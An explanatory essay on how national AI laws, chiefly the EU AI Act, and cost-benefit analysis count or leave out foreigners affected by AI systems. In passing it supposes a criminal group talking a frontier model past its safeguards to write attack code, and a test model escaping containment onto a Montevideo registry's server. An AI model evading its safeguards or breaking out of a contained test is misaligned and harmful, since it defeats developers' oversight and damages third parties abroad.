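# Whose interests count when national AI regulation governs systems that affect foreigners

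## Who the affected foreigners are, and where a rule can leave them out

National AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official policies through which a state sets conditions on how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. A leading example is the EU AI Act of 2024 (the EU acts here much as a state does), which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026. Legislators write such rules for the political community that elects them, but the AI systems they regulate can also affect people outside it. A government can use one to process visa applications from every continent, and a company can sell one to a police force overseas. Whose interests do lawmakers count when they regulate AI, and what happens to the people they leave out?

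Here, "foreigner" means anyone who is not a citizen of the regulating state, wherever they are. "Non-citizens" are foreigners who live in that state, are at its border or have applied to enter it. "Persons abroad" are foreigners who are outside the state and not trying to enter it.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, states that companies frequently deploy AI systems outside the jurisdiction where they were developed, and that harm may occur in countries other than the one where a developer built or trained the system. This statement does not measure how much harm occurs. It matters because few countries build the leading models. Of the models from 2024 that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from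 China, so for most people in the world the government that oversees the developer is a foreign one.

Americans and Europeans are also foreigners under other states' AI rules, and harm can reach them from abroad. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), countries with weak rules or little technical capacity may inadvertently become sources of failures and misuse that spread abroad, and developers elsewhere may train later systems on the harmful outputs.

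### Five positions

A foreigner can stand in at least five different relations to a state's AI rules. The people in these examples are invented.

Some affected foreigners live in the regulating state. Suppose a Ghanaian nurse in Hamburg applies for a hospital post, and the hospital's software ranks her below candidates with German diplomas. She may well have the same legal protection from the software as the citizens who applied, but she cannot vote for national lawmakers.

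People who apply to enter a country want something that the state may refuse. For example, when a student in Lagos applies for a visa, the consulate's program might flag her file for extra checks because of what earlier applicants from her city did. Citizens do not go through that program, so few voters have a personal reason to ask how well it works.

Another group is people under foreign surveillance. For example, an engineer in Amman emails a supplier, another country's intelligence service collects the messages, and a language model summarises them and raises a flag. The engineer has not asked that country for anything and will probably never hear of the flag.

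Exports create another relation. A police force buys face-recognition software from a company overseas, the software matches a shopkeeper to the photograph of a wanted man, and officers arrest the shopkeeper. The state that regulates the company has no dealings with him, because the company only sold the tool and another government used it.

Finally, a person may be harmed when a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, fails, even if nobody aimed it at them or sold it in their country. For example, a clinic in Peru could lose its patient records after a criminal group talks such a model past its safeguards and has it write the attack code. Such failures can spread because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and one flaw can appear in all of them.

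The five cases differ in the person's tie to the regulating state. The nurse lives there and pays taxes there. The student has applied for a visa, and the engineer is a target. The shopkeeper's only tie is a sale between other parties, and the clinic's patients have no tie beyond the harm. A person's tie can also change. If the student gets her visa, she becomes a resident.

AI systems can sort people by perceived foreignness as well as by citizenship. *Manifestations of Xenophobia in AI Systems* (Tomasev, Leader Maynard and Gabriel, 2022) defines xenophobia as penalising people for seeming foreign, so a citizen with a foreign name or accent can suffer it too. The paper also separates two questions that critics of border technology often treat as one: whether a system disadvantages foreigners beyond the legal differences between citizens and non-citizens, and whether those legal differences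 are themselves defensible. The requirement that only non-citizens hold visas is not a fault in visa software, but the software is at fault if it sends applicants from one city to extra checks more often than the visa rules warrant. One can identify that fault without deciding whether the visa rules are justified.

### How far a state's law reaches

Whether a state may regulate on behalf of any of these people depends on its jurisdiction, its legal authority over persons, property and conduct. Lawyers distinguish between the authority to make law, to apply it in court and to enforce it. Under customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, a state may make law wherever it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*.

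Territory is the plainest basis for regulation. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, whoever does it. Nationality also lets a state regulate what its own citizens, residents and companies do elsewhere. On this basis, the United States forbids American firms from bribing foreign officials. A state may also regulate foreign conduct that has a substantial effect at home, as many states do when companies abroad fix prices.

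A law has extraterritorial effect when a state applies it beyond its borders, though Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, calls the term elusive because it has no agreed definition. Such a law need not benefit people in the countries where it applies. Title VII, the main US statute against employment discrimination, extends to jobs in foreign countries but covers only US citizens there, so it does not protect a Kenyan working alongside them in Nairobi. The EU AI Act similarly binds providers in other countries if they sell into the EU market, chiefly to protect people inside that market.

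The rules on jurisdiction allow a state to protect outsiders, because it can bind a developer in its territory whoever is harmed. Domestic law sets tighter limits. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only to conduct in the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, a reading the Supreme Court adopted by five votes to four in *Abitron* (2023).

A government's power to enforce its laws does not reach as far as its power to make them. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised deepfakes, several governments acted against it separately. Just Security reported that Indonesia banned Grok but could not force action elsewhere, and that the jurisdiction of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, "ended at the English Channel". Grok could still produce the images for users in some other places.

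### The vocabulary of AI law

AI statutes attach duties to particular actors and particular systems. The definitions in the EU AI Act matter most, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with the July changes marked. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. If a company builds visa-screening software and a migration ministry runs it, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. A ministry that writes and runs its own software is both. The student whose file the software processes is an affected person, a term the Act uses but does not define.

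A high-risk system is lawful only if the companies and agencies responsible for it meet certain duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and checks on training data. Systems are classed as high-risk either because they are safety components of products that already need outside certification or because their use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

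The EU category closest to frontier models is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. Classification depends on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

An export licence is the permission a seller must get from its own government before sending a listed item abroad. Unlike a safety law, which sets general conditions in advance, licensing lets an official examine one sale to one buyer, ask what the buyer will do with the item, and refuse the licence.

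### Six points at which a foreigner can drop out

Lawmakers and officials can count foreigners or leave them out when they set a rule's scope, weigh its costs and benefits, write its exemptions, define the harm it should prevent, decide who receives information, or provide remedies. They can count a person at one of these points and still leave that person out at another.

A rule's scope determines which places, companies and effects it covers. A rule based on location covers the nurse in Hamburg but not the clinic in Peru, while one based on citizenship may leave out the nurse as well. The EU's legislators based scope on location and the EU market.

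Officials weigh gains and losses earlier, while they are still deciding whether a rule is worth having. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses to count "standing". Dobes writes in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis* that the orthodox national answer is "the whole of society", or at least the country's legal citizens. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, report that most government agencies give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance. The choice can decide the result. For example, a testing duty might cost developers 50 million euros and avert 30 million in damage at home and 100 million abroad. It would show a net loss of 20 million on a domestic count and a net gain of 80 million on a global one.

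Exemptions remove some uses from a rule's scope, and the national security exemption is the one that matters to the engineer in Amman. The EU Act's version excludes any system that an operator uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the operator is a private company. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An accident at that stage could hurt people anywhere.

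A rule can cover someone and still not recognise what happened to them as harm. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014), the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes people's interests, which rest on material conditions such as health, security and housing, from their concerns, which include dignity and justice. If lawmakers define harm as death, injury and damage to property, the patients in Peru may qualify, but the engineer, who has lost only privacy, does not. Definitions can also be limited to effects in a particular place. The EU Act, for example, defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the Union market.

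A rule can leave foreigners without information about a system's risks, and this is easy to overlook because information protects nobody directly. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. China, the EU and the United States are among the jurisdictions that have begun to require or encourage more transparency and incident reporting. But a company that must report an incident ordinarily reports it to an authority in the regulating state. Unless that authority passes the warning on, the health ministry in Lima may first learn of a flaw when a clinic is attacked.

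Remedies are hard to get even for citizens. Victims struggle to trace harm to a specific design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the application's builder, the deployer and the user. The shopkeeper, as a foreigner, also needs a court that will hear a claim against a company abroad and, if he wins, a way to collect where the company keeps its money.

### Three senses of "counting"

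People who say that foreigners should count, or already do, may mean any of three things. The first is protection, where a rule obliges somebody to treat foreigners with care. The second is weight, where officials consider foreigners' gains and losses when they make the rule. The third is a say in making the rule.

Foreigners can have protection, weight or a say without having all three. The nurse in Hamburg can have protection without a vote. If officials count the Peruvian patients in their estimate but reject the testing duty as too expensive, the patients have weight but no protection. A business association from Lagos might comment on a draft rule, and so have a small say, although nothing in the draft applies to Nigeria.

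People abroad can also benefit without counting in any of these senses. A developer that repairs a model to satisfy its home regulator may well ship the repaired version everywhere, which would make the clinic safer. But nobody owes the clinic that repair, and the developer could later sell a less safe version abroad without breaking the rule.

Cost-benefit analysts have made similar distinctions. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, which lists foreigners among the problematic cases, describes several ways to give people standing. Analysts can give them weight by counting their preferences, or their welfare if they cannot express preferences. People can have a say by taking part in the decision. Others whom they did not choose can also represent them, which falls somewhere between weight and a say. An official who speaks for Peruvian patients may do it well, but the patients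 cannot dismiss that official.

People can also have more or less say in a decision. Stewart, writing about international bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the World Bank, separates shared authority to decide from accountability, and reserves the word "accountability" for arrangements in which identifiable people can demand an account, judge the conduct and obtain a sanction or remedy. Published reasons, transparency and chances to comment form a looser class, open to many more people. The same distinctions apply to a ministry that drafts AI rules. An open comment period would let the engineer in Amman submit an objection, but the ministry could ignore it. A right to sue would be accountability in Stewart's sense, so without a remedy the shopkeeper lacks both protection and a way to hold the decision-makers to account. One contributor to the *AJIL Symposium* (2013) on Opinio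 Juris, an international law blog, went as far as to describe sovereigns as trustees of humanity, an idea that would give foreigners a voice in other states' decisions.

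## Whom national AI laws cover: territory, residence and nationality

The scope clauses in the AI laws of the EU, China, South Korea and Vietnam depend on where a company sells a system, where an organisation uses it, or where it has effects. None depends on the citizenship of the person affected.

### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act opens with a list of those to whom the Act applies. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, four entries decide most cases that involve foreigners:

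- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market in the Union, or put systems into service there, wherever the provider is based;
- deployers "that have their place of establishment or are located within the Union";
- providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union";
- "affected persons that are located in the Union".

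The other entries cover importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system with their own product, and the EU representatives of foreign providers.

The entry on providers depends on two definitions. Placing a system on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, in the Union. On a plain reading, a company with its offices and staff in Lyon does neither if it sells only to buyers in Asia.

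The entry on deployers contains no such condition. A Dutch bank that uses software to score loan applicants in Jakarta is a deployer established in the Union, and the entry doesn't require its customers to be in Europe. The bank could argue that this use falls outside the Act because Article 1 describes the Act's rules as governing the use of AI systems "in the Union".

Legislators added the provision on output to the EU AI Act partly so that companies could not escape the Act by running a system abroad and sending the results to Europe. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, give the example of a firm in Lagos that generates a credit score a European lender relies on, and that may then have duties under EU law. They list the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need interpretation. The wording adds to the doubt because the matching recital, a part of the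 preamble that guides interpretation, refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article itself requires only that someone uses it there. The legal article *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) treats this difference as significant. If a client passes the Lagos firm's score to a European lender without telling the firm, the firm has no duties if intention counts, but may have duties it could not have foreseen if use is enough.

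Article 2 also exempts several activities from the Act. The national security exemption covers the output of systems abroad if it is used in the Union only for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU intelligence service can thus buy finished analyses from a foreign contractor without bringing the contractor under the Act. Public authorities of other countries are exempt when they use AI under police or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU or a member state, provided there are adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. If a foreign police force matches a face with its own software and sends the result to Italy under such an agreement, the Act does not apply to that force. Article 2 also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, as well as work on a system before its release.

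EU legislators amended Article 2 of the AI Act in July 2026 but left its list of those covered unchanged. They rewrote the paragraphs on product-safety and data-protection law and added one on overlapping product rules, according to the official text republished in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### China, South Korea and Vietnam

China regulates AI through separate measures for particular technologies. Gong, in *Preparing for compliance*, names those on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as the three most important. Several ministries issued the generative AI rules, the Interim Measures, in July 2023, and Zou and Zhang examine them in detail in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. Article 2 of the Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio, video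 or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company whose chatbot serves only customers in Brazil therefore has no duties to them under the Measures. Article 20 lets the internet regulator tell the responsible bodies to take technical or other action against services from abroad that break Chinese rules.

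South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a broader scope. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, but excludes certain AI used only for defence or national security. The Act distinguishes users, who receive an AI product or service, from affected persons, whose life, safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects. Article 4 mentions users but not affected persons. If a foreign recruiter's software rejects an engineer in Busan who has never used it, the engineer is an affected person but not a user, so the Act would reach the recruiter only if the rejection also counted as an effect on the Korean market.

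Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, applies to Vietnamese organisations and individuals and to foreign ones that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It too leaves out activities solely for defence and security.

Wang (2024), in *Do not go gentle into that good night*, compared the EU and China before the Korean and Vietnamese laws existed. According to Wang, the EU explicitly extends its rules abroad and has more triggers for doing so, while China's technology-by-technology rules have a narrower territorial scope. But the number of triggers is only a rough guide to a law's reach, because the single, short effects test in Korea's Article 4 could cover conduct that the EU's more specific list misses.

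### Nationality and location

Legislators can also define a law's scope by people's legal status. The US Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records about individuals, protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover a foreign student in Boston. Congress later gave citizens of some partner countries limited rights to sue.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people "whatever their nationality or place of residence" (Recital 14). Under Article 3, an organisation established in the Union must comply when it processes personal data as part of its activities there, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The GDPR therefore covers the records of a patient in Lima who has never been to Europe if a company in Dublin handles them. An organisation outside the Union must comply when it offers goods or services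 to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there.

The AI Act also applies regardless of nationality, but location matters more. The phrase "affected persons that are located in the Union" covers an undocumented migrant in Naples but not a Neapolitan who has moved to Lima. Article 2 also leaves the GDPR intact, so a person abroad can have rights over the data an AI system uses but none under the AI Act over the system itself.

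### Four people under Article 2

The people in these examples are again invented.

If the Greek asylum service uses software to rate the reliability of documents from an asylum seeker in Athens, the EU AI Act covers everyone involved. The company that supplied the software is a provider on the Union market even if it is American, the asylum service is a deployer in the Union, and the asylum seeker is an affected person located there. Annex III lists software for examining asylum claims, so both the company and the service will have the Act's duties for high-risk systems, subject to exemptions for migration authorities.

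Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces most of it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not entitle the asylum seeker to a ruling on their own case. Article 86 is more useful to an individual because it gives them a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from most kinds of Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless EU or national law restricts the right. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to Annex III uses until December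 2027, so the asylum service could argue that nobody can invoke the right yet.

The student in Lagos is in a weaker position. Suppose the foreign ministry of an EU country uses software to assess her application. The ministry is a deployer in the Union and the software's supplier is a provider on the Union market, so both will have the same duties as in Athens. But it is uncertain whether she can ask for an explanation, because Article 86 gives that right to "any affected person", while Article 2 applies the Act to affected persons located in the Union, and she is outside it.

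The first reading favours the ministry, and it is supported by the fact that affected persons have no duties under the Act, so listing them in Article 2 would have little purpose if it did not determine who holds rights such as the one in Article 86. However, Article 86 places a duty on deployers, the ministry is clearly a deployer covered by the Act, and the legislators could have written "any affected person in the Union" if they had meant to limit the right that way. The second reading fits the words of Article 86 better, but a court could reasonably choose the first. A complaint under Article 85 is easier because it is open to "any natural or legal person", not only affected persons. She can also rely on the GDPR, which applies to the ministry's handling of her data, including at its consulate.

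A school in Almaty uses cameras made in Lyon to infer from children's faces whether they are bored or upset. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in schools, except for medical and safety uses. But the Act does not ban the export of systems that it prohibits within the EU, and Article 2 does not cover this case because the manufacturer sells the product only outside the EU and the school is in Kazakhstan and uses the results there. A pupil's parents could write to a French authority, but they would have no infringement to complain about, and no deployer would owe them an explanation.

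The outcome could change if the manufacturer analyses the footage itself on servers in Lyon. A lawyer could then argue that the manufacturer is using the system under its own authority, making it a deployer located in the Union, though the school would probably still count as the one in charge. The GDPR would apply more clearly, since a company in France would be processing the pupil's data. If the school runs the software on its own computers and the manufacturer never handles the footage, neither the AI Act nor the GDPR protects the pupil.

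A land registry in Montevideo discovers that a model being tested by a Californian company has entered its server. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption for testing before release applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The question may soon matter in practice, because formal EU investigations over similar break-ins could open in December, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

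The company might also have been using the model internally by then. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act can cover internal use, for example if the developer uses its own system in the Union or gives its staff there the output of a system that runs abroad, but accepts that the question is open. All of these arguments depend on a link between the company and the Union, which the break-in in Montevideo would not provide.

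Even if the Act applied, it would do little for the registry. Article 85 lets legal persons complain, which on its face includes a foreign public body, but the complaint goes to a national authority, and only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The national authority may ask the Commission to act where this is necessary for the authority's own tasks. Article 89 gives a separate right to complain about the developers of these models only to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on them. Article 86 does not help either, because nobody made a decision about the registry.

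### Outward reach for people at home

Under these clauses, a foreigner abroad is more likely to acquire duties than rights. The firm in Lagos may have to meet EU standards when it scores a borrower in Europe, but the Act does not protect the Nigerians the firm scores for a Nigerian bank. The recital on output, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), gives the aims as preventing circumvention and "effective protection of natural persons located in the Union". Wang also lists protecting citizens at home among the primary goals of extraterritorial AI law, and adds that such laws help a state set global standards and gain influence.

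The EU AI Act also limits regulators' corrective powers to the Union market. If a national authority finds that a provider wrongly classified a system as low-risk, or that a system presents a risk even though it complies with the Act, the provider must correct every copy it has made available on that market. Articles 80 and 82, which set out these procedures, do not require the provider to correct copies it sold in Kazakhstan or to warn buyers there.

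People abroad still get some protection. Before an EU ministry can lawfully use new visa software, the supplier must check its training data and document how it works, which should help a student applying from Lagos whether or not she can demand an explanation. Companies may also sell the compliant version everywhere, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing views on how likely that is. On one view, companies can easily split AI compliance by market because the trained model stays the same and only the documents around it change. A company could give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost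 too much. Both may be partly right, in which case people abroad would benefit from changes to the model but would not get the same information about it.

### The limits of a state's authority

A defender of these scope clauses can reply that a state has limited authority to legislate for people elsewhere. The law professor Criddle argues in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that self-determination gives each national polity the right to decide the laws that govern it within its territory, and that extraterritorial lawmaking can violate this right. Supporters of extraterritorial lawmaking credit it with stronger international norms and global public goods, while critics see a "legal imperialism" through which powerful states dominate weaker ones. Wang shares the critics' worry and notes that a state's ability to apply its law abroad depends on the size and attractiveness of its market. On the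 defender's view, Kazakhstan should decide what happens in its classrooms, and the EU respects that by not applying its own law there.

Criddle's objection is a good reason not to impose EU duties on the school in Almaty. It is a much weaker reason not to regulate the manufacturer in Lyon, which is a European company on European soil. An export rule would reduce what Kazakhstan could buy, and its government might well resent that, but Kazakh law would still govern Kazakh schools. The objection applies more strongly to the duties the EU already imposes on firms in Lagos.

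The reply also depends on each state being able to protect its own people, and many cannot protect them from a foreign developer. Schwab and colleagues collected provisions on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of those jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Their governments can neither license nor tax these companies. Uruguay has full authority over the land registry in Montevideo but little power over the company in California, which California's legislators could regulate directly.

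## Foreign gains and losses in the cost-benefit analysis of rules

California's legislators could require AI developers to take precautions that would protect the land registry in Montevideo. They would first have to decide that the rule is worth its cost, and their decision may depend on whether they count losses in Uruguay.

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis to help them judge rules. Analysts describe the world without the rule, called the baseline, and predict how the rule and its main alternatives would change it. They put a money value on each change, often the amount the people affected would pay to get or avoid it. If an effect is uncertain, they multiply its value by its probability. They reduce the value of later gains and losses by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, and then add everything up.

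Analysts doing a cost-benefit analysis need to know whose gains and losses to include, which is the question of standing. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*, recall that when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers estimated how much worse off the spill had left Americans. The researchers did not estimate the loss to Canadians or Japanese people, so any such loss did not affect the total.

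### Circular A-4

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal agencies' rules for the White House, issued its main guidance on cost-benefit analysis, Circular A-4, in 2003. OMB told agencies to focus on a rule's benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report any likely effects beyond the country's borders separately. The main total therefore includes effects on a Ghanaian nurse who lives in Ohio or an American who has retired to Lima, but not on a student in Lagos who applies for a US visa.

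Howard and Schwartz (2017) note in *Think Global* that US agencies typically give foreign firms operating in the United States the same weight as domestic firms, so in a fuel economy rule a dollar of cost to Toyota counts as much as a dollar of cost to Ford. An analysis of an AI rule done this way would include a foreign developer's cost of complying in the American market, while harm to foreigners from an American developer's accident would appear, if at all, in a separate report.

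OMB published a revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to Hay and Xie's *Circular A-4* (2023), which compares the draft with the 2003 text, the draft still focused the main analysis on citizens and residents "in many circumstances", but let agencies include effects on non-citizens abroad in certain contexts, for instance where this would help them cooperate with foreign regulators. An agency that made a global total its main result would normally have to add a domestic total, unless it could not separate the effects accurately. The final text kept this exception, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023).

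In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), who used to run OMB's regulatory review office, found the contexts for counting people abroad generally reasonable but objected strongly to the exception. She argued that an agency could impose a net loss on the United States to benefit other countries and hide this from the public. This is a good objection to publishing only a global total, but publishing a domestic total as well would answer it and let readers see how much the choice between them mattered.

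The revised Circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to ordinary final rules from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump ordered OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February.

### The social cost of carbon

Climate policy provides the best-documented case of standing changing a result. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas spreads through the atmosphere, so most of the damage from a ton emitted in the United States falls on people in other countries.

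From 2010 the Obama administration counted worldwide damage when it estimated the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. This was rare. Gayer and Viscusi found only one earlier US analysis that had counted foreigners' benefits, a 1980 study of uranium milling that included Canadians and Mexicans. The central estimate rose from $21 a ton to about $42 by 2016. The first Trump administration switched to counting damage within the United States. GAO, Congress's audit office, compared the two approaches for a ton emitted in 2020, using the same 3 percent discount rate and the same year's dollars, and reported a worldwide estimate of $50 and a domestic estimate of $7.

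The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage, and its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later adopted a figure of $190. The rise from $50 to $190 came mainly from newer models of climate damage and a lower discount rate. It did not come from a change in standing, since both figures are global.

Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that new guidance had revoked the official $190 estimate and told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless their statutes plainly required it. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, had written that the calculation suffered from "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science". Argus Media reported that where the law does require an analysis, agencies are to consider only domestic effects unless the law also demands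 more. In most cases, then, the guidance excludes climate losses to Americans as well as to foreigners.

The domestic share of worldwide climate damage is uncertain. The Obama administration's experts estimated it at 7 to 10 percent using a climate model and at 23 percent using the US share of the world economy. Gayer and Viscusi applied this range to the Clean Power Plan, EPA's 2014 proposal to limit emissions from power plants. EPA had valued the climate benefits at $30 billion in 2030. The benefits to Americans alone came to between $2.1 billion and $6.9 billion, less than the rule's $7.3 billion cost. EPA also expected large health benefits from cleaner air, so the case for the plan did not depend on this comparison.

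Even when counting foreign effects changes the total, it does not always change the decision. In 2015 the US Forest Service analysed a proposal to allow new coal mines in Colorado. It concluded that the mines were acceptable if only damage to Americans counted, but that doing nothing might be better if damage elsewhere counted too. It proposed to go ahead. After criticism, it dropped the domestic estimates in 2016. Howard and Schwartz report that it also lowered its emissions forecast and still recommended approval.

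### An accident in the sums

A national rule that reduces AI accidents, like one that reduces carbon emissions, can prevent losses in many countries. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a testing rule costs domestic developers $1 billion a year and cuts by 0.5 percentage points the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the world $500 billion. The expected worldwide benefit is 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, which is well above the cost. If a quarter of the loss would fall at home, the domestic benefit is $0.625 billion a year, so the rule fails a cost-benefit test that counts only domestic benefits.

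Officials don't have to choose between counting foreigners fully and ignoring them. They can multiply each dollar of foreign benefit by a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

net benefit = domestic benefit + (*w* × foreign benefit) − cost

Here the net benefit is 0.625 + 1.875*w* − 1, where *w* is the weight given to foreign losses. This is zero when *w* is 0.2, so the rule passes if a dollar lost abroad counts for more than twenty cents.

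Foreigners may also bear some of the cost. If the developers raise prices worldwide and foreign customers pay 40 percent of the $1 billion, the domestic cost falls to $0.6 billion, and the rule narrowly passes the cost-benefit test even though the analysis excludes effects on foreigners.

| Whose dollars count | Benefit | Cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's, equally | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
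| Domestic only | 0.625 | 1 | −0.375 |
| Foreign benefit at one fifth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Domestic only, with foreign customers paying 40% of the cost | 0.625 | 0.6 | +0.025 |

(Invented figures, in billions of dollars a year.)

Gayer and Viscusi, arguing against the global count, similarly say that anyone who includes benefits to the whole world should also include costs to the whole world. By the same principle, an agency should not count a rule's costs to foreigners while leaving out its benefits to them.

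### The case for a domestic count

Gayer and Viscusi hold that analysts should add up benefits across the political community that bears the cost. Within a federation, the national government can pay one state to clean up a river for the states downstream. No world government pays the United States to protect Peruvians, so on this view American analysts have no reason to count benefits to them. They add that the executive orders behind US regulatory analysis refer to "the American people", and that giving foreigners equal weight across all policies would shift resources in ways that the citizens paying for those policies would not choose.

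The legal part of this argument is weaker than it may seem, because agencies may be free to count effects on foreigners without being obliged to. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that EPA did not have to consider how an asbestos ban would affect people outside the United States, after a Canadian mining company complained. In 2016 another appeals court held that the Department of Energy had "acted reasonably" when it counted global climate benefits. The two rulings concern different statutes and are compatible. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014), a reply to an earlier version of Gayer and Viscusi's paper, calls the choice a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. Gayer and Viscusi largely agree, saying the real question is whether a global count is appropriate, not whether it is legal.

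### The case for a global count

Sunstein (2022), in *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*, sets out four arguments for the global carbon figure. One is that experts know too little to calculate a purely domestic number. Another, often called spillback, is that harm abroad affects the home country through trade, migration, disease or conflict, and also reaches its citizens overseas. Sunstein rejects both as grounds for using the full global figure, and the worked example suggests why spillback is not enough. If some of the foreign loss returns to the home country, analysts should add only that part to the domestic loss. In the example, a fifth of the foreign loss would have to return before the rule broke even. That is possible for an accident that shuts down banks or ports in many countries at once, but analysts would have to show it.

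Sunstein thinks reciprocity is a much stronger argument. If every country counts only its own losses, every country regulates too little, and all end up worse off than if they had counted each other's losses too. The Clean Air Act already includes a reciprocal arrangement. Representatives of a country harmed by American pollution may appear at the relevant public hearings if their country gives the United States essentially the same rights.

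It is harder to say how much reciprocity to expect. Climate Impact Lab's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* compared pledges under the Paris climate agreement and found that other countries had promised cuts of 6.1 to 6.8 tons for every ton the United States pledged. If the American ton brought about all the others, Americans would gain from seven or more tons, worth $50 to $55 at GAO's domestic figure of $7 per ton, which is about the same as the global estimate. But many countries might have made their cuts anyway, and Gayer and Viscusi warn that some could even do less if Americans did more. Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, derives conditions under which a self-interested country would adopt the global figure, but concludes that countries would find it harder to agree on a particular value than people often assume.

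For AI, the reciprocity argument works best between states that have leading developers of their own. In the worked sum, if a rival state copied the testing rule and its developers posed the same risk, its rule would bring the first state another $0.625 billion a year in benefits. Even a purely domestic count would then favour acting if the chance of being copied were above 60 percent. Reciprocity therefore gives American officials a reason to count Chinese losses, but hardly any reason to count losses in Peru, which has no frontier developer to regulate and so has little to offer in return.

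Sunstein's remaining argument is the moral one that a state should take account of the harm it does to outsiders. He also finds this argument much stronger than the first two, although open to objections. Gayer and Viscusi allow for a weaker version. If Americans care about people abroad, analysts can include what they would pay to protect them, which would probably mean a fractional weight. Gayer and Viscusi say that nobody yet has a sound empirical basis for its size. In the worked example, the answer depends on whether the weight is above or below 0.2.

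### European and British guidance

The European Commission has long asked its officials to consider foreign effects without telling them how much weight to give them. Its 2009 guidelines, which Gayer and Viscusi quote, required impact assessments to identify likely effects "both inside and outside the EU". The person writing the assessment decided whether to include foreign costs and benefits when comparing options, and had only to explain the choice. The Better Regulation guidelines have since replaced that text, and their accompanying toolbox covers effects on developing countries separately. The EU treaties also require the EU to take account of its development aims in any policy likely to affect those countries.

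The British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, the Green Book, starts with effects on UK society. Its 2003 edition asked officials to quantify effects on non-residents separately where this was reasonable and might affect the conclusion. It also advised that a proposal should generally not go ahead if it left the UK with a net cost, a test that the testing rule in the worked sum would fail.

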